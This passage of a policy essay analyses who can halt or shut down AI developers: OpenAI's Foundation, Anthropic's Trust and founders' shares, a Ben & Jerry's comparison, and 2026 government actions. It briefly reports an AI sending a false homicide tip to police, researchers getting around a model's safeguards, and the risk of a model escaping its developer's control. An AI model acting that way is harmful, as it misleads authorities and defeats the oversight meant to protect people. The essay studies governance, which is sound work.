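| Customers and agencies | Users | Through politics, or through the overseer's own use of the product |
| The wider economy | The public | Directly for regulators and elected officials, and through the mission for a nonprofit or trust |

The endowment is the only one of these pressures that affects the overseer directly, without anyone having to complain. At Anthropic, nearly all the financial pressure falls on the company's directors, executives and staff. The trustees feel it when those people bring it to them, much as OpenAI's executives did when they told the board that the company would die. Although the trustees own no shares, they come under the pressure themselves if they accept that closing the company would be a disaster for its mission.

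Even a trustee who ignores all such pressure has reason to consider the wider losses from a shutdown. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity," and humanity includes people with pensions invested in Anthropic and jobs at its suppliers. An overseer who takes that purpose seriously ought to count their losses in c once, as harm to the public, and not again because the people affected protest loudly.

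Partners that depend on a company can also want a credible safety check on it. Amazon has a stake in Anthropic worth over $200 billion and a contract worth $110 billion, and could lose most of both if a disaster led governments to ban Claude. It would therefore gain from an overseer who stopped a dangerous release in time. But Amazon would want partial stops that keep Anthropic in business, and would presumably prefer an overseer who couldn't shut down the whole company.

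The share sale gives some evidence of what investors expected. Two days before trading began, Anthropic estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share and told buyers on the front page of the offering document that trustees with no financial interest would generally choose most of its directors. The shares sold for $83. Buyers can't have thought a shutdown was likely. They may have judged the trustees too weak or too cautious to order one, or they may have expected the company to behave well enough that the trustees would have no reason to.

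## Who can overrule the overseers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, so they can order something expensive without losing money themselves. But a threat to close a company is weak if its leaders can remove the people who make it. No investor can dismiss OpenAI's overseer, though the overseer and the company's board are largely the same people. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company, but its founders and employees can apparently overrule them if they act together.

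### OpenAI's Foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that set the conditions under which the state would not object to the company's restructuring. Delaware's attorney general finished reviewing the same plan that week. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the memorandum lets the OpenAI Foundation keep the authority to appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures. It can also halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds, so it does not have to show that anyone broke a rule.

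However, the committee usually acts after the company's leaders have made a decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from new models, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee has to learn of that decision in time and oppose it.

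Investors can't dismiss the people on that committee. The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, which is why Fried and Reiter class them as fully insulated. Even if other shareholders managed to vote out a director of OpenAI Group, the Foundation would choose the replacement. OpenAI would also find it hard to remove these powers quietly, because California could object that the company had broken the conditions.

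The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, so a threat to replace the company's directors is partly a threat to replace themselves. If they came to think the company was too dangerous, they could vote to stop its work without threatening anyone. But they would have to judge plans they had approved as company directors. Bank supervisors face a similar difficulty when closing a bank would expose their own earlier mistakes.

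Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, which adds to the temptation. OpenAI has tried to limit the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Kolter and Christiano can bring bad news to the other directors, but they are too few to outvote them.

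### Anthropic's Trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share has no expiry date. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of the company's board.

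The Trust had four trustees and one vacant seat in late October 2026. Neil Shah, the chair, runs a global health organization, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The fourth, Ben Bernanke, chaired the Federal Reserve when Lehman Brothers failed and AIG was rescued, so he has rare experience of deciding the fate of a giant company. The founders helped select the first trustees. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

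Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the Trust as able to stop the company's decisions, but the Trust can apparently do so only through directors who agree with it. The directors are business figures with views of their own, such as Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

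The Trust's majority is also narrow. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's four seats was empty in early October. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Zinner adds that after the stock market offering, filling one of the four seats requires an extra approval. If the person who must approve sides with management in a dispute, the Trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats.

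The other three seats depend on the general stockholder vote, which the founders control. A holding company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has one share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote, however many shares Anthropic issues. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote that share, its votes are divided in the same proportion as those of the publicly traded Class A shares. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, four founders can decide almost anything that goes to a stockholder vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing control.

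Employees other than the founders hold a third kind of special share, Class E. Anthropic says only that these shares carry a vote on "certain limited matters" and no economic rights. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that an employee who joins a rival loses them. The voters will therefore be people whose jobs depend on Anthropic staying open.

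### Who can change the Trust

Accounts written before the stock market offering describe a different override. In 2023 the Trust's outside lawyers explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that trustees and stockholders could amend the Trust together, and that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it alone. The required supermajority would grow over time, because the lawyers expected commitment to matter more as the technology became more powerful. The exact percentages stayed private. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from that period, objected that the company had never shown the Trust could do anything Anthropic's stockholders disliked.

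By October 2026 the charter contained no override. It allowed the Trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. loops inferred that any way to dismantle the Trust had to be in the Trust's own agreement, which was still private. Anthropic published that agreement on October 26 as an exhibit to its filing.

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, but this one-line summary omits how large the employees' vote must be. Stokel-Walker says any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties, which is consistent with the founders being unable to act alone.

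Who those parties are matters more than the percentages. Investors held the 2023 override and might use it if the trustees cost them too much money. If Mowshowitz is right, the new override depends on Anthropic's leaders and employees, the people a threat to shut down the company is supposed to deter.

Employees could still be a check on the founders, because they know more about their company's models than any outside investor does. If they believed a model was dangerous, they might refuse to help remove the trustees who had tried to stop it. OpenAI's staff sided almost unanimously with management in 2023, but the directors had given them no convincing reason to do otherwise. Anthropic's trustees would need to have a much better explanation ready.

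### Whether either overseer could dissolve its company

The Foundation could appoint directors willing to pass a resolution to dissolve OpenAI Group, but holders of a majority of the voting stock would also have to approve. The Foundation's stake of roughly 26 percent is well short of that. If votes follow the stakes announced in October 2025, adding Microsoft's 27 percent would give the Foundation a majority. Without Microsoft, it would need the holders of just over half of the remaining 47 percent, most of whom would be voting to destroy their own investment.

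At Anthropic, four directors chosen by the Trust could pass the resolution to dissolve the company. If one of their seats were empty, the other three would probably need the vote of a director elected by the founders. The resolution would then go to the stockholders. The Trust's share carries no vote on general stockholder matters, and the founders' 50.1 percent is enough to approve or block the resolution. Dissolving Anthropic therefore requires the approval of both the board and the founders.

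| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The Foundation chooses all of them | The Trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' share decides the other three |
| Who can halt a release | The Foundation's safety committee, or the company's board | The company's board |
| Who must approve a dissolution | The board and holders of most of the voting stock | The board and, in practice, the founders |
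| Who can remove the overseer | No investor | The founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the filing |

Either overseer could instead try to stop the work and leave the legal entity in place. At Anthropic, the trustees would first have to agree that the work must stop. They would then ask their four directors to order a halt, and would replace any who refused. Any new directors would need time to examine the evidence, and the work would stop only if management obeyed the order. Meanwhile, the founders could ask the employees to help change the Trust.

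Even a temporary shutdown order could be useful, because a halt of a few weeks might be long enough to test a suspicious model or alert a government. But if the founders and employees later reversed the order, it would not have closed the company, and the trustees might by then have lost their positions.

### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter know of only one other company, an ice cream maker, that raised money from investors and then let self-appointed guardians override them for the sake of a sharply conflicting mission.

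Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To win over a business known for its progressive politics, it agreed to a board of 11 on which it filled only two seats. The other nine directors were independent and chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could ask for one of them to leave. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The independent directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and they could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand.

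The arrangement lasted about 20 years without an open break. In 2008 the Unilever-appointed chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say they objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever kept the factory open. The directors also considered suing Unilever at times, but the public heard little of these disputes.

Avi Zinger, a local licensee, had made and sold the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, including in territories beyond the country's 1967 borders. Activists had pressed the board since about 2014 to end sales in those territories. In July 2020, two years after Anuradha Mittal became chair, the board told management to plan for this. Zinger could not simply comply, because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers based on where they live.

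On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive also promised that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement." The board sent its own statement to NBC saying it had not agreed to this.

Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and customers began boycotts. An activist investor got involved, and lawsuits followed in two countries. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, which Fried and Reiter say was far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. (Other things also affect the value of a company that size, so the directors may not have caused the whole loss.)

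In 2022, before the old license expired, Unilever gave Zinger what he needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories permanently, so the board's decision never took effect. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. That December Ben & Jerry's adopted new term limits for directors and ousted Mittal, and a report at the time said it planned to remove three directors in all. By May 2026, when Fried and Reiter published their paper, most of the independent directors had left and one lawsuit between the directors and Unilever was still going on.

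### Whether guardians do too much

Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble," meaning that guardians harm investors and also set back their own mission. They see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. They argue that it arises because nobody can write a good incentive scheme for a goal as open-ended as benefiting humanity. Investors also can't dismiss the guardians, so little restrains guardians who act rashly or take up a cause outside their mission. Fried and Reiter argue that Ben & Jerry's directors took up such a cause. The company's founding documents described a "nonpartisan" mission concerned with matters such as sustainability and farming. They conclude that an override is a sensible protection for investors.

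Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper describes, but doesn't name the dispute or the side. This work doesn't make the paper's argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the account of Ben & Jerry's against the directors' own filings, which describe the decision on Israel as part of the social mission.

The claim that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted is somewhat overstated. Zinger had been selling in the territories for decades and would probably have continued without the board's decision. The decision made the directors' position worse, because he no longer needed their company's consent to renew, but much of that harm came from Unilever's response. If Unilever had accepted the decision, investors would still have suffered, but sales in the territories might have ended as the directors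 wanted.

It is also hard to say how insulated these guardians were. Unilever had no formal right to dismiss them, yet it defeated their most important decision within a year, and the company later ousted their chair. Unilever controlled the finances, the staff and the chief executive, and used them to get around a board it couldn't remove. A company's leaders might conclude that they can ignore guardians who depend on managers to carry out their orders. OpenAI's Foundation is in a stronger position because it can replace the board that appoints the managers.

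Failure in both cases looks bad, but two cases are too few to show much. One company had operated under its guardians for two decades, and the other had guardians because it began as a nonprofit. Fried and Reiter say that guardians might work well indefinitely at some firms. They exclude companies such as Novo Nordisk and Hershey, where a foundation or trust controls a business with outside investors, because those missions fit well with making money. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means the theory has been tested only where conflict was most likely.

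### Whether an override leaves them doing too little

The more common criticism is that guardians give in. Fried and Reiter cite several versions, including a Harvard Law Review note that concludes a drift toward profit may be inevitable. They also cite Levine-Schnur and Ofir, who call the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic" because these directors usually lack shareholder support or financial leverage. Fried and Reiter accept that an override makes this problem worse. It limits the guardians' ability to harm investors by limiting their ability to do anything investors dislike.

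In the earlier model, the leaders complied only if they thought the chance of closure was above 20 percent. Suppose they think there is a 40 percent chance that the trustees will order a closure. With no override, they comply. If they also think that an override would undo the order 60 percent of the time, the chance of a lasting closure falls to 16 percent. They then take the risk, even though the trustees are just as willing to order a closure as before.

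The trustees may then also become less willing to act. The mission-minded overseer described earlier would accept a loss of 15 to prevent a harm of 30, so acting is worth 15 if the closure lasts. If an override follows, the company carries on without that overseer to protect its mission, which might be a loss of 20. With a 60 percent chance of an override, the expected gain from acting is 6 and the expected loss is 12, so the overseer does nothing. An outsider who sees that the trustees never use their power might think them timid.

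An override is also most likely to defeat the Trust's largest intervention, a shutdown. Nobody is likely to start a fight over the Trust because its directors delayed one product by a month. But closing Anthropic would wipe out most of the company's value, giving every shareholder and employee a reason to try to reverse the decision. Investors would say the override was designed for that case, but it removes protection for anyone relying on the Trust as a last resort.

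Whether an override is worth having depends on how often guardians make mistakes and how much harm their justified closures prevent. For example, guardians might order ten closures, of which nine are mistakes that each cause 40 units of harm and one prevents a net 200 units. An override that blocked all ten would avoid 360 units of harm and allow 200, so it would be worth having. If the justified closure would have prevented a net 1,000 units, the same override would do much more harm than good, even though the guardians were wrong nine times out of ten.

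The cases of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI offer some evidence of how often guardians are wrong, but they can't show how much harm would result if someone blocked a justified closure of an AI company. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI, unlike ice cream, could pose a major threat to humanity, and say they don't know whether fully insulated guardians at OpenAI are good for society. Their argument is strongest as advice to people buying shares.

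### Whether people would refrain from using it

An override would do less harm if its holders could be trusted not to use it when humanity was really at risk. One argument for trusting investors is that they want to survive as much as anyone, so they would overrule the overseers only when the overseers were being foolish.

That may be true of an obvious and immediate danger, but it is doubtful for the kind of risk an overseer would probably have to judge. Suppose an investor has $100,000 in Anthropic and would pay that much to avoid a 1 percent chance of being killed. If closing the company would remove the whole danger, this investor should accept a closure once the risk passes 1 percent. If rivals would carry on the work and closing Anthropic would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the risk would have to pass 10 percent. In that case, a rational but selfish investor would vote to overrule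 trustees who wanted to act on a 5 percent risk of killing everyone. Someone who also counted strangers' lives would accept a closure much sooner.

Shareholders also have to believe the warning. The strongest evidence about a dangerous model might be confidential, or too technical for most of them to judge, while everyone would see the share price fall. Fund managers who vote shares bought with other people's savings would have another reason to hesitate, since their clients hired them to make money.

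At Anthropic, though, outside investors no longer have the deciding vote. According to the filing, which Lichtenberg quotes, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. The argument now has to be about the founders and employees. They are better informed than investors and may well care more about the danger, but they are also more likely to believe that Anthropic is part of the solution.

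Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, because it thinks most such measures would be useless unless the whole industry adopted them. The company also told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. People who hold these views think that q is low, so they could overrule the Trust in good conscience during a real emergency. Even people who weren't greedy and accepted that the danger was real could do this if they thought the next company would be worse.

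## What governments can do to stop an AI company

People who think the next company would be worse have a reason to keep Anthropic open, but that reason disappears if somebody can stop the next company too. Only a government could do that. As of early December 2026, no American or European authority had the kind of power over AI developers that bank regulators have over banks. Several authorities could fine a developer or block one of its products. In 2026 the US government also used laws written for other purposes to take two stronger measures against Anthropic.

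### Powers over models and conduct

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest formal power to stop a model. The European Commission can request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task), withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has had this power since August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent of a year's sales at the third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion. But the power covers only the European market, so a developer could keep training the model and selling it everywhere else.

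American state laws are weaker. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, roughly what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with similar duties and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law lets an official order a model off the market. New York's legislature first voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits the ban.

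The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete facial-recognition models built from users' pictures. Judges have also put receivers in charge of fraudulent businesses at the FTC's request, and the businesses often close as a result. But a company whose products mostly work as advertised is not fraudulent, even if its research is dangerous.

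The White House has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes as "morally binding." The accord encourages companies to adopt internal controls and hire outside auditors, who report to a committee of each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports, and the accord carries no sanctions. On December 3, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. An auditor's findings might persuade a board to act, but the accord provides no way to compel a board that refuses.

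The administration has taken some steps to oversee AI companies. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. The president's AI task force then declared that reporting such incidents was "not optional," according to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

| Public body | What it can stop | Whose agreement it needs first |
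|---|---|---|
| European Commission | One model, in Europe | Nobody's, though the company can go to court |
| California and New York | Nothing directly, but they can seek fines | A judge's |
| FTC | A deceptive practice, and sometimes a model built through it | Usually a judge's, unless the company settles |
| Commerce Department | Foreign access to a model | Nobody's |
| Defense Department | Use of a product in military work | Nobody's |
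| State attorney general | The whole company | A judge's |

Only the attorney general can ask a court to end the whole company, and judges prefer milder remedies. The conditions that California and Delaware set for OpenAI's restructuring bind only OpenAI.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. Judge Rita Lin described these events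 in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If he refused, the department would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military's partners and other agencies. Congress created that label to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Hegseth also raised the alternative of declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how one company could be both a likely saboteur and an essential supplier.

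Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." An official wrote the four-page justification the following Monday.

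The formal designation would have kept Anthropic out of contracts for national-security systems, and the company would have lost its other federal customers under Trump's order. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity was far more dangerous. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, and they supply much of the computing power that Claude runs on. If they had obeyed the ban literally, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing power and might well have had to close. American officials had brought down the Latvian bank ABLV in a similar way, by threatening its access to dollars.

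The government later conceded that no statute authorized the ban and did not defend it in court. Lin pointed out that the department could still have enforced it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that disobeyed. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. That loss would have been serious but survivable for a company that took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter.

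Meanwhile, officials kept dealing with Anthropic. Civilian agencies cut it off within days, but the military gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, who had written its justification, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. White House officials were soon discussing how to work with Anthropic on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had started using it. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic needed no injunction, partly because nobody had yet terminated its federal contracts.

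### What the courts have decided

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin suspended the measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law about covert sabotage to an open disagreement over contract terms. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but the government dropped this argument after Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

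The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that on April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation during the case. The judges thought a financial risk to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply in wartime. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain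 risk*).

At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called AI "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She was right that nobody can fully predict what a model will do, but the government conceded in the California case that this is equally true of other companies' models. If unpredictability and a loss of trust are enough to justify excluding a supplier, the department could exclude any AI company it quarrels with. The technology trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress had other threats in mind.

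On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive. For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott.

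### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Its older models stayed available.

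Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick feared Chinese and Russian military intelligence could exploit the models. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow, that rival models had similar ones, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry.

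The legal basis for Lutnick's letter was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had concluded in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but Lutnick could send the letter without anyone's approval, and the models were unavailable long before a judge could have ruled.

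Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, then ended the standoff on June 30 by lifting the controls on both Mythos and Fable. Anthropic promised to give federal reviewers its future models before release. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* adds that the company had also added safeguards. Anthropic had reportedly turned down earlier requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, so the order got results that the requests had not.

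### Threatening a company the government needs

Hegseth's threat was believable, since the government began carrying it out before his deadline passed, but it did not change Anthropic's mind. By February 26 the company's leaders had good reason to take the threat seriously. They must either have expected to lose less than the orders suggested, perhaps because they trusted the courts, or have cared more about the two restrictions than about the money. Anthropic told the court that giving up the restrictions would undermine its founding purpose.

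The government acted even though it relied on Claude, but officials arranged both measures to protect their own access. The military allowed itself six months of continued service, and federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos back. These exceptions reduced c, the overseer's cost, by leaving other people to bear most of it. Hegseth could also turn to other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. When Anthropic had something officials particularly wanted, as with Mythos, the two sides were soon discussing how to work together again.

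A full shutdown would be harder on the government, because even with an exemption it could not get new models from a company that had closed. It could probably keep using the last version it had installed for a while, since Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model on the military's systems. This makes a shutdown less disruptive for the government, but it also lowers q, the share of harm prevented, if the installed model is itself the danger.

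### Using a safety power for other purposes

If Lin is right, officials used a law against sabotage to punish a company for criticizing them. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's claim that the designation violated its free speech rights, so whether this was an abuse is unsettled. Either way, the government threatened a penalty that could have closed an AI developer to make it remove safety restrictions, which shows that a power to shut down reckless companies can also be used against careful ones.

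The export controls are a harder case. The security concern seems to have been genuine, and the government lifted the controls once Anthropic had added safeguards. But officials did not publish the letter at the time, and it did not explain the concern in detail. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that nobody outside the government could tell why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, which led some people to suspect a connection with the Pentagon dispute. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" or extreme caution about national security.

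This uncertainty weakens deterrence, because a company's leaders need to believe that behaving safely will protect them from a crippling order. If they think the order is just as likely whether or not they behave safely, they would do better to work on staying in favor with the president.

Government action against a company may also discourage companies from disclosing dangers. Anthropic had warned that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and the security researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word." In the Pentagon case, 38 people working in AI told Lin that the measures would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. An overseer needs such people to speak openly in order to judge whether a company is too dangerous to continue.

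### Whether governments should have a stronger power

The events of 2026 can be used to argue for a stronger public power as well as a weaker one. Officials acted in secret and on doubtful legal grounds partly because they had no proper law to use. Just Security argues that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option but private, one-off orders. Anthropic itself said during the export dispute that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a fair and transparent process. A statute could require officials to publish their reasons and produce technical evidence. But it would not stop them from inventing reasons, and courts that defer to the government on national security might not examine those reasons closely.

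A government also has two advantages over a board or trust. It oversees many companies, so stopping one can make its next threat more believable. It can also stop rivals from taking over the work. In the earlier example, closing a company whose rivals were three months behind prevented only about 6 percent of the expected harm. If the government stops the American rivals too, and the nearest Chinese developer is nine months behind, the delay prevents about 17 percent. All these figures are illustrative. The loss to the country would also be much larger, because it would go without a whole industry's new work.

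Competition with China is the usual argument against such a power. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, warned in June that the export controls would push Chinese-born researchers to return to China and make investors doubt that American AI companies were a safe investment. Losing those researchers would lower q directly, because they would take their skills to a foreign rival. People who think a Chinese lead would itself be dangerous also have to add that danger to c.

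This argument is weaker when an American company is the source of the danger to America. If a model is likely to escape its developer's control, staying ahead of China does not make it safe to run. The June order also shows that rivalry can be a reason to stop a model, since Lutnick said he feared that China and Russia would use it. But rivalry does rule out a long shutdown that foreign developers ignore. To prevent harm for more than a few months, a government would need those developers to stop as well, through an agreement with their governments or by denying them the chips they need.

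## Ways to make a shutdown power more believable

Agreements between governments can take years, and an overseer may need a credible threat sooner. In the earlier model, closing a company has to prevent more harm (qH) than it does to the overseer (c), and the leaders' expected loss (πL) has to exceed their gain from taking the risk (g). A design can therefore help by raising q, π or L, or by lowering c.

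### Promises to stop

The simplest design is a promise by the company itself. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project." But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, and in late 2026 it was still competing with all its rivals. In November 2023, it discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have resembled what the charter describes, but the talks ended quickly.

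Anthropic made a more specific promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in 2023. It said it would pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It loosened that commitment in February 2026. Kydland and Prescott would have expected this, because a company that can rewrite its own promise is most tempted to do so when keeping it becomes expensive.

That June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems might soon design their own successors and called for a way for companies to pause development together. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic conceded that one company could pause more easily than many, but argued that pausing alone would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going. In the model's terms, Anthropic thought q was too low. Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic's condition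 that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" must stop on the same terms.

In September its chief executive seemed to go further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
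2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, and Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus that followed in October as committing Anthropic to the evaluators but leaving the rest to the whole industry, and as playing down how much the company would give up for safety. The essay and the prospectus differ more in tone than in substance, and neither commits Anthropic to stop if its rivals don't.

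In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but promises that Anthropic would stop alone if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic's leaders would make that judgment, and they could believe the danger was very high without reaching that conclusion. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Someone who believes this can still want Anthropic to continue, if other companies would cause most of that risk anyway.

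### Partial stops in 2026

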